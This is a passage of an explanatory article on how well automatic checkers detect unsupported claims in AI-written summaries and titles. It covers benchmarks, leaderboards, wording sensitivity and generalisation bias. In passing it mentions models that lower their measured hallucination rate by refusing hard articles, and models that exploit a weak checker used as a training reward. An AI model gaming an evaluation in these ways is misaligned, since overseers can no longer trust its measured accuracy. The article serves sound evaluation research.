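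The 2024 results varied even more between datasets. On REVEAL, 16 of the 18 checkers that *MiniCheck* compared scored above 80%. On ExpertQA, which has answers to experts' questions, all 18 scored between 52% and 60%. An editor who chooses a checker by its average score could therefore get one that is nearly useless for a particular kind of text.

### FaithBench

*FaithBench* (Bao, Li and colleagues, 2024) is a deliberate collection of hard cases. Ten language models from eight families summarised each passage, and five detectors judged the summaries. The researchers kept passages where the detectors disagreed about at least seven of the ten summaries, then removed those that were garbled or needed specialist knowledge of European sports. This left 660 summaries of 66 passages. Tamber and colleagues used a version with 75 passages.

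Eleven people, most of them specialists in detecting hallucinations, marked the unsupported parts of each summary and gave each part one of three labels:

- Questionable: people could reasonably disagree about whether the source supports it.
- Benign: the source does not support it, but common knowledge or reasoning does, and a reader would accept or welcome it.
- Unwanted: the source contradicts it, or it is neither supported by the source nor true.

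If an alert said only that a court had issued a warrant for Netanyahu, adding "Israeli prime minister" to the summary would be labeled benign, while "Netanyahu arrested" would be labeled unwanted. Each summary received the worst label given to any of its parts.

The specialists often disagreed at first, with agreement no better than chance in some batches, and then discussed their differences. Bao and colleagues measured agreement with Krippendorff's alpha, which, like kappa, is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for chance. Alpha reached 0.748 for telling consistent summaries from unwanted ones, but only 0.58 when "questionable" was a separate category.

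How borderline additions are counted also affects how models rank for faithfulness. Claude 3.5 Sonnet had unwanted content in 49% of its summaries of these difficult passages, the fourth-lowest share of the ten models. When questionable and benign content was also counted, its share rose to 84% and it dropped to joint seventh.

Human writers also add background that isn't in the source. *Summarization is Not Dead Yet* (Liu, Whitehouse and colleagues, 2026) compared human-written summaries with those of five language models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6. On science news, the human summaries scored below the models' average when the researchers checked claims only against the source, but not when they used outside knowledge. The instructions for that dataset had invited explanations of technical terms. A source-only benchmark would count a correct explanation as an error if it wasn't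 in the source, which is suitable for auditing overclaims but not for ranking writers in general.

The best detector on FaithBench, GPT-4-Turbo, had a balanced accuracy of only 57.7%, with questionable content counted as unfaithful and benign content as faithful. Scores were low partly because the researchers chose summaries on which detectors disagreed. If five detectors split three to two on a summary, at most three of them can be right, so their average accuracy on that summary can't be above 60%. But the MiniCheck models weren't used in the selection and still scored 50% to 55%, so the cases were hard for other detectors too.

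These scores measure performance on disputed cases and are a poor guide to performance on ordinary summaries. Bao and colleagues left out obvious errors because detectors already caught them reliably. When Tamber and colleagues also dropped the questionable and benign summaries, the best method scored 68.8%. That method was a simple prompt to o3-mini, an OpenAI model that generates reasoning before it answers.

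### FaithJudge

Showing the judge some labelled examples helped much more. Tamber and colleagues built FaithJudge, which gives an LLM judge the source text, the summary to check, and other summaries of the same source in which people have marked and labelled the unsupported parts, with references to the relevant passages. For each FaithBench summary it checked, the judge received the other nine summaries of the same source. With o3-mini as the judge, balanced accuracy rose from 68.8% to 84.0%.

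| Human label | Summaries | Flagged by FaithJudge |
|---|---|---|
| Unwanted | 396 | 322 (81%) |
| Questionable | 67 | 38 (57%) |
| Benign | 84 | 34 (40%) |
| Consistent | 203 | 27 (13%) |

With more examples, the judge caught more unfaithful summaries, while its false alarms rose only slightly. The examples probably help because different models tend to make mistakes at the same places in a text. If three models have confused two people in an article, the judge can check whether the next summary does too. Some of the improvement may also come from learning what these particular annotators counted as unfaithful.

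FaithJudge needs human labels for every source text. That is practical for a leaderboard, where each new model summarises the same articles, but not for a phone alert about a story that broke ten minutes ago. The judge therefore reached 84% with labels that a newsroom would rarely have.

### Vectara's leaderboard

Vectara's hallucination leaderboard started in 2023 and is probably the best-known ranking of language models by faithfulness. Vectara gives each model an article and asks for a concise summary that uses only information in the article, draws no inferences and is at most a fifth as long. Its checker, HHEM (the Hughes Hallucination Evaluation Model), scores each summary from 0 to 1, and a model's hallucination rate is the share of its summaries that score below 0.5. Refusals don't count towards the rate, but the leaderboard also lists how often each model answers, so readers can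 see when a model may have lowered its rate by refusing difficult articles.

By 2025 the top models had similar scores on the original set of about 1,000 articles, most of them short. In late 2025 the company introduced a new set of more than 7,700 articles, some as long as 32,000 tokens. They include legal, medical and financial texts, and about half are technical or otherwise complex. Error rates rose, as the company had intended, and were higher for long and complex articles.

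Vectara reported these rates at the launch:

| Model | Hallucination rate |
|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | 3.3% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 13.6% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5, Grok 4, DeepSeek-R1, GPT-OSS-120B | Above 10% |

Newer flagship models have since replaced most of these, so the figures don't tell us how the best models of December 2026 perform. But a more capable model isn't necessarily a more faithful summariser by this measure. Gemini 3 Pro, which had only just come out, missed the top 25, while a small, cheap model from the same company came first.

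All of these rates depend on HHEM. Vectara sells access to it, along with a tool that corrects hallucinations, and recommends both at the end of its announcement, so it has a commercial interest in making hallucinations look common and measurable. But its researchers also worked on FaithBench and FaithJudge, which showed HHEM doing badly. On FaithBench's hard cases, the 2024 commercial version had a balanced accuracy of 55.7%, and the open version had 51.4%.

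If HHEM flags only 3.3% of a model's summaries, it can't be wrongly flagging many more than 3.3% of the faithful ones, although every flag could be a false alarm. It could also be missing many unfaithful summaries, so the model's true rate could be much higher than 3.3%. Wizwand's *Answer-level hallucination detection on RAGTruth ++* (2026) lists a Vectara checker with a precision of 100% and a recall of 26.9%. This may not be the version behind the leaderboard, but a checker with that precision and recall would flag 3.3% of summaries when the true rate was about 12%.

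The rankings are uncertain too. Tamber and colleagues compared rankings of ten models, which make 45 pairs. The leaderboard, which still used its old articles at the time, ordered 16 pairs differently from FaithBench's human labels, and FaithJudge ordered six differently. HHEM's mistakes may not explain all 16 differences, because the leaderboard's articles were easier on average than FaithBench's.

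### Errors in the labels

All of these scores treat human labels as correct. Atasoy, Mutlu and colleagues (2026), in *Do Benchmarks Underestimate LLM Performance?*, tested this assumption on two older benchmarks, SummEval and QAGS-C, which combine annotators' answers differently. In SummEval, a summary counts as faithful only if all three experts gave it full marks for consistency. In QAGS-C, each sentence needs the approval of two out of three annotators. A summary that one annotator doubts counts as unfaithful in SummEval but can count as faithful in QAGS-C.

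The researchers asked GPT-5 Mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash to find the first unsupported phrase in each summary and explain the problem. They collected every case where the two models and the benchmark label did not all agree. There were 41 among QAGS-C's 235 summaries and 242 among SummEval's 1,600. Two people reviewed all 41 QAGS-C cases and the first 100 SummEval cases.

When both models disagreed with the benchmark's label, the reviewers agreed with the models in 15 of 21 cases from QAGS-C (71%) and 55 of 63 from SummEval (87%). They agreed more often when the models had flagged a summary that the original annotators had passed (43 of 44 cases) than when the models had passed a summary that the annotators had flagged (27 of 40). The annotators had apparently overlooked errors that were easy to confirm once someone pointed to the phrase.

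On QAGS-C, the review changed 22 of the 235 labels, so a checker that matched the new labels perfectly would have scored about 91% on the old ones. With the new labels, Gemini's accuracy rose from 87.7% to 96.2%, and GPT-5 Mini's from 86.0% to 90.2%. The gap between the two models grew from 1.7 points to 6, so small differences on such benchmarks are weak evidence that one checker is more accurate than another.

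However, the review favoured the models in several ways. Both reviewers were among the paper's authors, and they saw the models' explanations before deciding. If they still disagreed after discussion, they settled the label by a vote that included the two models' verdicts. Nobody rechecked summaries where both models agreed with the label, so any shared errors remain. For SummEval, the researchers also assumed the 142 unreviewed cases would have turned out like the first 100. Blind reviewers might have changed fewer labels, but persuasion alone is unlikely to explain 43 out of 44.

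LLM judges are not always so reliable. *Real-World Summarization* (Schmidtová, Dušek and Mahamood, 2025) compares the errors that crowd workers and LLM judges marked in 496 short "highlights", which a language model had written from hotel descriptions. Two people annotated each highlight, and the two sets of annotations contained 320 and 315 errors. GPT-4o marked 556, often giving nonsensical reasons, and Gemma 3 marked 178. The o3-mini model marked very few, but those were accurate. When the researchers told the models to be more lenient and showed them a correct highlight, the models marked more errors.

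The human annotations were also poor. Only 24% of the crowd workers passed the attention checks, one of which was a highlight about views across the Hudson River from a hotel in Dubai. Gemma 3 and o3-mini both passed. The travel company's experts reviewed 60 of the errors that crowd workers had marked and found that 32 were not errors. Schmidtová and colleagues suspect that workers who couldn't quickly find a fact in a long description marked it as unsupported.

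They also tested automatic scores on 120 other highlights, each judged by about 20 people who had passed an attention check. An older entailment model based on DeBERTa had a correlation of 0.08 with the human judgments, while a newer one reached 0.67. Counting shared words gave 0.63. The weak results Williams got with a DeBERTa model on clinical trials may therefore be partly due to that model.

Expertise doesn't guarantee good labels either. In *DeepFact*, Huang, Ribeiro and colleagues asked PhD-level specialists to check claims from AI-written research reports, including some whose correct labels the researchers already knew. Working without assistance, the specialists labeled 60.8% of those correctly. Checking a research report is harder than checking a title against one article, but a single expert's verdict is not enough to settle a difficult case.

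### What a flag is worth

Suppose 50 of 1,000 titles overclaim, and a checker catches 80% of them and wrongly flags 10% of the supported titles. Its balanced accuracy is 85%, about the same as FaithJudge's.

| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overclaims | 40 | 10 | 50 |
| Supported titles | 95 | 855 | 950 |
| Total | 135 | 865 | 1,000 |

Only 40 of the 135 flags are right, so precision is about 30%. Precision is higher on benchmarks because unfaithful texts are much more common in them. Among the FaithBench summaries with a clear label, two thirds were unfaithful, and 92% of FaithJudge's flags were right. If only 5% of the summaries were unfaithful and the error rates stayed the same, about 24% of its flags would be right.

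If a publisher blocked every flagged title, the share of overclaims among the published titles would drop from 5% to 1.2%, but 95 good titles would also be blocked. Whether that is acceptable depends on what can replace the blocked titles. A phone that rejects an AI summary can show the original alerts instead, so a false alarm only takes up a little more screen space. A newsroom with nothing else to print would need a threshold that flags fewer titles. A checker with very high precision, like the one from Vectara on Wizwand's list, could be good for blocking even though its low recall means it misses most errors.

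The checker is more useful for choosing what a person should read. About one in every three or four of the 135 flagged titles is an overclaim, compared with one in 20 titles picked at random. An editor who reads only the flagged titles has over 85% fewer to read and can still find 40 of the 50 overclaims. But most flags will be wrong, so a tired editor may start approving all the flagged titles without checking them. Flags that give a specific phrase and a reason are quicker to check, though these can also mislead the editor. The editor must also read some unflagged titles to learn what the checker misses, and only about one in 87 of those is an overclaim.

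Estimating how often a system overclaims requires a correction. The checker flags 13.5% of the titles, nearly three times the true rate of 5%. If *f* is the share flagged, *c* the share of overclaims that the checker catches and *a* the share of supported titles that it wrongly flags, the true rate is:

*r* = (*f* − *a*) / (*c* − *a*)

Here that gives (0.135 − 0.10) / (0.80 − 0.10) = 0.05, which is correct. But the result is very sensitive to *a*. If the auditor assumes 10% but the checker really flags 12% of supported titles, the estimate is 7.7%, and if it really flags 8%, the estimate is 2.3%. FaithBench's 203 consistent summaries are only enough to estimate FaithJudge's false-alarm rate to within about five percentage points either way. Running the checker on more titles wouldn't help, because the same mistake in *a* would affect all of them. For the same reason, Vectara's 7,700 articles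 reduce the effect of chance on its rates but not the effect of HHEM's errors.

To estimate the rate of overclaiming once, it may be simpler to have careful people label a random sample of titles. With 400 titles and a true rate of 5%, the estimate would usually fall between about 3% and 7%. A checker is better suited to tracking one system over time, as long as the checker's error rates stay the same. Even then, the share of titles flagged changes less than the share that overclaim. If overclaims doubled from 5% to 10% of titles, flagged titles would rise only from 13.5% to 17%.

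## What happens when the same claim is worded differently?

A checker's error rates can change even if only the wording of the claims changes. Suppose a publisher switches to a headline model that copies less from the articles. If the checker gives lower scores to unfamiliar wording, it will flag more titles, and the publisher may wrongly conclude that the new model overclaims more often.

Wording can mislead a checker in two ways. A faithful title can get a low score because it uses different words from the source, and an overclaim can get a high score because it reuses the source's words. Two new titles for the diary study show how little wording and support have to do with each other:

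- "Desk staff who took midday strolls said they slept slightly longer, though it is unclear why"
- "120 office workers who walked at lunch reported 11 minutes more sleep a night"

The title about desk staff is supported, although "who" is the only one of its 16 words that appears in the study. The title about 120 workers consists of two passages copied from the study, so its *copy share*, the fraction of an output's words that lie in passages taken verbatim from the source, is 100%. It is still wrong because some of the 120 did not walk, so it overstates how many people the finding is based on.

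### Shared words

Entailment models learn to associate shared words with support because the two usually occur together in training data. According to *Large Language Models Are Still Misled by Simple Bias Ensembles* (2025), language models tend to answer "entailment" when more than 80% of the words overlap, even if the right answer is "neutral" or "contradiction". When less than 20% overlap, they lean towards "neutral". High overlap would therefore make the title about 120 workers more likely to be judged as supported, and low overlap would make the one about desk staff less likely. A speculative word such as "might" in either text also pushes the answer towards entailment, so a model may accept a confident title for a hedged source, which is a typical overclaim.

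Sentences can share every word and still differ in meaning. *When Does Meaning Backfire?* (2025) gives the example of "The judge advised the scientist" and "The scientist advised the judge".

Copying affected scores in early research on summaries too. *Faithful or Extractive?* (2021) reports that summarisers that copied a larger share of their text tended to score higher on every faithfulness measure it examined. Those scores may be right, since copied sentences are usually faithful. But *Spurious Correlations in Reference-Free Evaluation of Text Generation* (2022) found that a simple measure of how much a summary copied in long passages agreed with human judgments about as well as one trained checker, and significantly better than another, FactCC. The measure can't distinguish a faithful summary from an unfaithful one that copies the same amount, so these checkers had learned little that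 was more useful than a count of copied words. The FNC-1 stance systems had a similar weakness, often labelling related pairs "unrelated" when the wording differed.

### Easy and hard cases

Ramprasad and Wallace tested whether newer checkers still depend on such cues. They compared SummaC, AlignScore, MiniCheck, GPT-4o-mini, QuestEval and UniEval. QuestEval generates questions about a summary and answers them from the source, while UniEval is a T5 model that answers yes-or-no questions about a summary's quality.

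They first trained a small neural network to predict human labels from surface features alone. These included the number of word pairs and names that the summary shared with its source, the share of new words, and how much shorter the summary was. The network's predictions then sorted the test summaries:

- Easy: the network was right, and its confidence was not in the lowest fifth.
- Hard: the network was wrong, and its confidence was not in the lowest fifth.
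- Medium: the network had low confidence, whether it was right or wrong.

Every checker did best on the easy summaries and worse on the hard ones. Performance dropped sharply for QuestEval and SummaC, and less for UniEval, MiniCheck and GPT-4o-mini.

The hard group should contain many summaries like the two new titles, whose surface features suggest the wrong label. It is also more likely to contain summaries that people labeled incorrectly. If an annotator missed an error that the network happened to predict, both the network and any accurate checker would count as wrong. Atasoy and colleagues found many missed errors in older benchmarks, so incorrect labels may explain part of the drop.

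### Harmless edits and real corrections

A more direct test is to edit a summary and see how its score changes. Ramprasad and Wallace used summaries that people had labelled inconsistent, each with a minimally corrected version. They also had a language model rewrite summaries in ways that should not affect whether the source supports them, such as paraphrasing, reordering sentences or replacing words with synonyms. A good checker's score should rise after a correction and barely change after a rewrite.

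A checker's score should improve when an error is corrected and stay about the same after a harmless edit. Only GPT-4o-mini did both consistently. QuestEval's scores did not meaningfully improve after corrections. Scores from SummaC, UniEval and AlignScore changed too much after harmless edits, and some checkers' scores changed more after a harmless edit than after a correction. An editor using such a checker to choose between two drafts couldn't tell whether the higher-scoring draft was more accurate or just worded differently.

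Another edit left the error in place and added an irrelevant sentence from the source. This raised most checkers' scores, in many cases by at least as much as a real correction did. Averaging explains some of the increase, since a well-supported extra sentence raises a summary's mean score.

Adding text with no factual content raised the scores of SummaC, UniEval, AlignScore and MiniCheck, but hardly changed GPT-4o-mini's. This weakness matters more when a checker's score is used as a training reward, because a model may learn to exploit it.

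### Rewritten summaries of long documents

Mujahid and colleagues extended these tests to long documents, using six checkers and 711 human-written summaries of science fiction stories, judgments of the European Court of Human Rights and computer science papers. GPT-4o rewrote each summary in seven ways: paraphrasing it, simplifying it, replacing words with synonyms, reducing its vocabulary, compressing it, inserting an unrelated sentence from the source, or adding negations that were supposed to preserve the meaning.

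The checkers were AlignScore, UniEval, Bespoke-MiniCheck, both versions of SummaC, and BARTScore, which estimates how probable a summary is given its source. These are some of the average scores for the legal summaries:

| Checker | Original | Paraphrased | Compressed | Source sentence added | Negated |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bespoke-MiniCheck | 0.84 | 0.85 | 0.84 | 0.78 | 0.40 |
| UniEval | 0.82 | 0.86 | 0.80 | 0.83 | 0.39 |
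| AlignScore | 0.52 | 0.38 | 0.42 | 0.58 | 0.38 |
| SummaC, simple version | 0.38 | 0.39 | 0.32 | 0.48 | 0.22 |
| SummaC, version with bins | 0.33 | 0.21 | 0.29 | 0.42 | 0.23 |
| BARTScore | 0.16 | 0.09 | 0.08 | 0.23 | 0.07 |

Bespoke-MiniCheck and UniEval were the most stable, except for large drops in their scores for negation. AlignScore's average for legal summaries fell from 0.52 to 0.38 after paraphrasing. With a threshold of 0.5, rewording alone would change a typical summary from supported to unsupported.

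These averages can hide changes in individual scores, because a paraphrase that raises one summary's score by 0.2 and lowers another's by 0.2 leaves the average the same. When Mujahid and colleagues measured the size of the changes regardless of direction, UniEval was among the less stable checkers for both legal summaries and stories. Its reaction to negation probably explains some of this instability, but its steady averages are still weaker evidence of stability than they appear.

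Bespoke-MiniCheck also had an advantage because it can process long inputs. It received whole documents, while the other checkers received only the passages most similar to each summary sentence. Rewording a sentence can change which passages are selected, so the other checkers may have lost points because they received worse evidence as well as because they misjudged the new wording.

### Negation

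Negation lowered scores on the stories as well as on the legal summaries. On the stories, Bespoke-MiniCheck's average fell from 0.56 to 0.30 and UniEval's from 0.68 to 0.32. Ramprasad and Wallace had also found that MiniCheck and UniEval often gave lower scores to negated rewrites. In one of their examples, a summary described someone who mistakenly believed a test was on a certain day. The rewrite described someone who did not realise the test was not on that day, which means nearly the same thing. A likely reason is that adding "not" usually changes a sentence's meaning, which is why FactCC's rules used it to produce incorrect examples.

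But many of the negations in the long-document study changed the meaning they were supposed to preserve. Mujahid and colleagues used an entailment model to compare each rewritten sentence with the original summary. The model labelled 54% to 68% of the sentences in the negated summaries as contradictions, compared with about 5% or less for every other edit. The researchers argue that a summary can keep its overall meaning even if some of its sentences look contradictory by themselves.

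In one example, the original summary described neural networks that learn from observations of fluids, usually in large datasets. In the negated version, the networks do not learn from such observations, and the datasets are small. The negated version also contradicts the original claim that the choice of network depends mainly on the physical problem. A checker should give the negated version a lower score because it changes what the summary claims.

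At least part of the drop was therefore correct, and some of the checkers that looked stable may have missed real errors. AlignScore's average for the stories rose from 0.18 to 0.20 after negation, which would be a bad result if many of the negated summaries contradicted the originals. Nobody labelled the rewritten summaries by hand, so we can't tell how much of each change in score was correct.

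Sensitivity to negation is a particular problem when checking for overclaims, because caveats often contain a negation. "Diary study does not show that lunchtime walks lengthen sleep" is a careful title that the diary study supports, but a checker that marks titles down for "not" could score it lower than a title that leaves out the caveat.

### Broad claims

The same study found that many checkers gave lower scores to sentences about legal judgments and stories when those sentences were broad, meaning they resembled much of their source. Scores fell most for AlignScore and BARTScore and less for SummaC, while those from UniEval and Bespoke-MiniCheck were comparatively stable.

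The researchers think these scores were too low because the evidence was scattered. If so, the search for evidence may have made the problem worse. When a sentence is moderately similar to everything in the source, no passage stands out, and the passages the program retrieves may contain only a small part of the evidence.

A title is often the broadest claim about a document, so this result matters more for titles than for most summary sentences. A threshold chosen on ordinary summary sentences could be too strict for titles. If supported sentences about details typically scored 0.65 and supported titles 0.45, a threshold of 0.5 would pass the sentences about details and reject the titles. A publisher should therefore use labelled titles to set the threshold.

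The bias could also affect the choice between candidate titles. A title about one striking result closely matches a single passage, while a title that represents the whole paper needs evidence from many passages. If the publisher picked the highest-scoring title, it would tend to be the one about the striking result, even if the paper as a whole supported the opposite conclusion.

### A judge's own beliefs

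GPT-4o-mini performed best on reworded claims in Ramprasad and Wallace's tests, but an LLM judge's prior knowledge can override the source. When altered Wikipedia articles contradicted that knowledge, GPT-4o-mini ranked an unsupported claim above a supported one in about 3% of cases.

The average gap between its scores for supported and unsupported claims was also significantly narrower with altered articles than with genuine ones. It still nearly always ranked the claims correctly, but a smaller gap makes mistakes more likely when a publisher applies a fixed threshold.

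Lee, Hwang and colleagues (2026) found much larger effects in *Judging Against the Reference*. They gave 13 judges a question, a reference answer and a candidate answer, and asked whether the candidate matched the reference. They then replaced the reference with a wrong answer. In one example, the reference and the candidate both named the racing driver Lando Norris, but the judge still marked the candidate incorrect.

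On a set of science questions, accuracy changed as follows when the wrong reference was a random answer of the same type, such as another person's name:

| Judge | Correct reference | Wrong reference |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 98.5% | 49.8% |
| Qwen-3-30B | 98.6% | 49.3% |
| Qwen-3-30B, reasoning version | 99.0% | 85.2% |
| GPT-5 | 97.6% | 95.3% |

A judge that rejected every candidate would score 50%, and the largest drops were for candidates that matched the wrong reference. The equivalent mistake in checking summaries would be to flag a summary that faithfully repeats an error in its source.

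Random answers can be absurd, though, while mistakes in real articles are usually plausible. When the wrong reference was plausible, GPT-4o's accuracy on the science questions was 77.1%. The effect was also smaller for facts that change quickly, probably because the judges had weaker beliefs about them, and larger for famous names. Judges should therefore be more reliable on breaking news than on headlines about celebrities.

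Telling GPT-4o more firmly to follow the reference reduced its drop on the science questions from 48.7 points to 34.1. Asking it to reason step by step increased the drop to 66.2 points when the wrong reference was random, but reduced it from 22.0 to 17.8 when the reference was plausible. A publisher could therefore make a judge less reliable with a prompt that seems like an improvement.

GPT-5's results suggest that newer models have largely overcome this problem, at least for short answers. However, *Task Matters* (2025) found that on tasks requiring a model's own knowledge, GPT-5.2 had the steepest decline of the models tested when the supplied text conflicted with what it knew. The paper suggests that judges' bias may therefore grow as models get stronger, but those tasks did not involve judging, so this is only indirect evidence about checkers. Neither study establishes how often current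 judges make this mistake on summaries.

### Newer judges

Both stress tests used checkers from 2024 or earlier and edits made by language models. Ramprasad and Wallace only spot-checked their edits, so a few rewrites that seemed harmless may have contained real errors. More recent work has tested newer judges on similar edits.

*Judge Reliability Harness* (2026) is a set of automatic tests for LLM judges. Some reverse the meaning of a text, which should reverse the judge's verdict. Others paraphrase the text or change its format or length, which should not affect the score.

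Ludwick and Hsiao (2026), in *SANE*, applied these tests to 11 newer judges and compared the judges' pass rates with their performance on 777 human-labelled examples from FaithBench. The judges had similarly high pass rates, although some were much better than others at recognising unfaithful summaries. The rank correlation between pass rates and performance on FaithBench was only 0.100.

This suggests that newer judges handle most simple rewording well. It also shows that a judge can be stable without being accurate, since one that gave every title a score of 0.8 would pass every paraphrase test. However, the result combines all the tests, and each judge was tested on only 55 cases, so we can't tell from the data how well the judges did on paraphrases alone.

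Ludwick and Hsiao's system uses a language model to write tests for a particular judge. The model reads the judge's instructions and some example texts to identify what the judge needs to detect. For a faithfulness judge, a test might add an unsupported cause to a supported title and require that the score not rise. Judges' pass rates on 165 tailored tests had a rank correlation of 0.852 with their performance on FaithBench. The tests were vetted by GPT-5.2 and not by a human, but the close agreement with human labels suggests that most of them were sound.

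A judge's verdict can depend on the wording of its instructions as well as the wording of the title. *JudgeSense* (2026) has 880 items for measuring this, each with two differently worded sets of instructions for the same decision. It starts from the premise that a judge can agree well with people on average and still change its verdict on individual items. A judge may also give different answers to identical instructions, so a changed verdict doesn't prove that the wording was responsible. A test of a title checker should therefore also run the original instructions more than once.

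### Training on paraphrases

One remedy is to train a checker to give a claim and its paraphrase the same score. Lin, Hong and colleagues (2026), in *Constrained Paraphrase Consistency for LLM Hallucination Detection*, made paraphrases by translating texts into French and back. Their training procedure minimises the checker's errors on the original examples and adds two penalties: one for errors on the paraphrases, and one for disagreement between the original and paraphrased predictions. For predictions *p* and *q*, the disagreement is

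*J*(*p*, *q*) = ½ [KL(*p* ‖ *q*) + KL(*q* ‖ *p*)]

where KL is a standard measure of how much one probability distribution differs from another. If the checker gives the original a probability of 0.8 and the paraphrase 0.7, *J* is about 0.03. If it gives the paraphrase 0.4, *J* is about 0.36. The procedure increases the weight of a penalty for as long as the checker exceeds the permitted level, so it doesn't need a weight chosen in advance.

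The resulting checker, which combthe disagreement penalty with the penalty for errors on paraphrases, had an average F1 of 79.7 on LLM-AggreFact, compared with 78.5 for the best earlier checker in the comparison. The disagreement penalty alone gave 78.4, and the paraphrase penalty alone gave 77.4.

The gain is small, and the benchmark doesn't measure what the method is for. Lin and colleagues did not report how much rewording a claim changed the checker's scores. They also paraphrased the source together with the claim, whereas a publisher needs stable scores for different titles of one unchanged article.

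Lin, Hong and colleagues (2026) used a related method in *Cross Paraphrastic Invariance Learning for Hallucination Detection*, training a checker on two kinds of pairs. The training brings the checker's internal representations of an example and its paraphrase closer together, and pushes apart those of supported and unsupported claims about the same document. The second kind of pair seems especially suitable for overclaims. The supported title for the diary study and "Lunchtime walks added 11 minutes to office workers' reported sleep" would form such a pair, and the checker could not use their shared vocabulary to tell them apart.

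The method reached an average F1 of 79.1 with only about 1% of the labelled examples in an existing training set. A version trained only on translations through Spanish scored 72.0, so the quality and variety of the paraphrases evidently matter. The two papers explain such differences in nearly opposite ways. One suggests that French works best because it is close to English and preserves the meaning, and the other suggests that Chinese works best because it is distant from English and produces more varied sentences.

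Training on paraphrases that change the meaning could make the checker worse at detecting overclaims. For example, if a translation turned "reported more sleep" into "slept more", the checker would learn to treat the two as equivalent and would miss that overclaim more often.

### Scoring several rewordings

A publisher can also score several rewordings of each title without changing the checker. *Conformal Prediction with Paraphrase-Aware Scoring for LLM Uncertainty Quantification* (2026) combines the scores from several paraphrases and uses the result in conformal prediction. This method returns a set of possible answers designed to include the right one at a chosen rate, such as 90%. If the set for a title contained both "supported" and "unsupported", the publisher would know that the checker's scores had not ruled out either answer. In a preliminary test on claims from the fact-checking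 dataset FEVER, combining the scores appeared to make the results more robust to rewording.

Averaging a title's scores across several rewordings can also help, if the effects of wording are mostly random. Suppose wording typically shifts a score by 0.15. Averaging five rewordings with independent shifts would reduce this to 0.15 / √5, or about 0.07. This could keep a faithful title from being wrongly flagged because it uses unfamiliar words, but it requires five checks instead of one.

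Averaging a checker's scores across rewordings can't correct a mistake that it makes on every one. A checker that can't distinguish correlation from cause will probably accept "Walking at lunch gave office workers 11 more minutes of reported sleep" as readily as "Lunchtime walks added 11 minutes". The paraphraser might also soften "added" to "was linked to", and the average would then include a score for a claim that the title doesn't make.

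The spread of scores across rewordings may be more useful than their average. If faithful rewordings of a title score anywhere from 0.3 to 0.8, the checker's result depends on the wording, and an editor should read the article before publishing the title.

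## Can a checker catch a claim that is only slightly too broad?

A summary can keep nearly every word of its source, contradict nothing in it and still broaden the finding, for example by changing "office workers who walked" to "people who walk". Peters and Chin-Yee (2025), in *Generalization Bias in Large Language Model Summarization of Scientific Research*, measured how often language models make such changes by comparing 4,900 summaries from ten models with the original scientific texts.

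### Summaries of science

The source texts were 200 abstracts, half from multidisciplinary journals such as *Science* and *Nature* and half from medical journals, and 100 full medical articles. A text counted as "generalised" if any of its claims about results took one of these forms:

- A generic statement, which describes a whole category in the present tense without a quantity, such as "parental warmth is protective".
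- Any other claim in the present tense, because the past tense limits a result to the people studied.
- A recommendation, such as advising a therapy for all patients with a condition.

The main measure was the number of summaries with a generalised conclusion minus the number of source texts with one. Of the 100 medical abstracts, 20 had a generalised conclusion. When LLaMA 3.3 70B received a plain request to summarise them, 89 of its summaries had one, so its rate was 69%. These are the rates for several models on the medical abstracts:

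| Model | Plain request | Told to work step by step | Told to avoid inaccuracies |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA 3.3 70B | 69% | 56% | 73% |
| ChatGPT-4o | 45% | 55% | 60% |
| DeepSeek | 26% | 48% | 67% |
| ChatGPT-4.5 | 21% | Not tested | Not tested |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 20% | Not tested | Not tested |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 11% | 19% | 4% |
| Claude 2 | −1% | Not tested | Not tested |

The paper's headline range of 26% to 73% comes from the top three models. Their true rates are somewhat higher, because only the 80 abstracts without a generalised conclusion could gain one. LLaMA 3.3 added one to 73 of those 80, or 91%.

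None of the Claude models differed significantly from the abstracts, but Claude 3.7 Sonnet came close. Its rate was one point below that of ChatGPT-4.5, which did differ significantly.

Telling the models not to introduce inaccuracies nearly doubled the overall odds of a generalised conclusion (odds ratio 1.90, 95% confidence interval 1.11 to 3.26), although Claude 3.5 Sonnet improved. Peters and Chin-Yee compare this to telling people not to think of a pink elephant. A simpler explanation is that the prompt may have produced longer summaries, which have more room for a generalised claim. One such claim was enough for a summary to count as generalised, and the analysis did not adjust for length.

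Lowering the *temperature*, which controls how randomly a model chooses words, worked better. The odds of a generalised conclusion were 76% lower at a temperature of 0 than at 0.7. However, many chat apps don't let users change the temperature.

The 100 medical articles also had summaries by experts in *NEJM Journal Watch*, a digest for doctors. The odds that a model's summary contained a generalised conclusion were 4.85 times the odds for an expert's summary. If 40% of the experts' summaries had contained one, that odds ratio would put the models' share at 76%, which is about twice the experts' share, not nearly five times. The ratio ranged from about 2 for GPT-4 Turbo to about 29 for DeepSeek, and the comparison included no Claude models. The experts were writing for other experts, so press officers might not have done as well.

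### Changes of tense

A program could apply this coding scheme quite easily, but it would be a poor detector of overclaims. Peters and Chin-Yee used the wording of the original text as their standard and did not judge whether the evidence justified the broader claim, which they acknowledge it sometimes does. Scientists also write this way. Of the 100 abstracts from multidisciplinary journals, 88 already had a generalised conclusion.

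The rates depend mostly on tense. The paper breaks down the changes by type for the four older models. In all eight combinations of model and prompt, the number of summaries that became generalised equals the number that changed from past to present tense. For example, both numbers are 41 for GPT-4 Turbo with a plain request. Generic statements are in the present tense by definition, so counting them separately hardly affects the total.

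Some of these changes seem harmless. One abstract reported that weight-loss surgery "was associated" with fewer obesity-related cancers than no surgery among adults with obesity. DeepSeek's summary changed this to "is associated" but presented it as the study's conclusion. The summary kept the population, the comparison and the correlation, so few readers would be misled.

In another example, an abstract reported that among women who had had diabetes in pregnancy, each additional healthy factor "was associated with" a lower risk of type 2 diabetes. ChatGPT-4o wrote that every additional healthy lifestyle choice "significantly lowers the risk". The paper lists this as a change of tense, but the summary also makes a more serious error by presenting a correlation as a cause.

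The scheme would also miss overclaims in the past tense. "Diary study confirmed that lunchtime walks lengthened office workers' sleep" contains no generic statement, present-tense claim or recommendation, so it would count as restricted. Because the same rules applied to models and experts, the results are good evidence that most of these models removed limits more often than experts did. They don't measure what share of the summaries would mislead a reader. For an editor, a change of tense is mainly a reason to check whether the population, comparison, time period or causal claim has changed too.

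### Models from 2026

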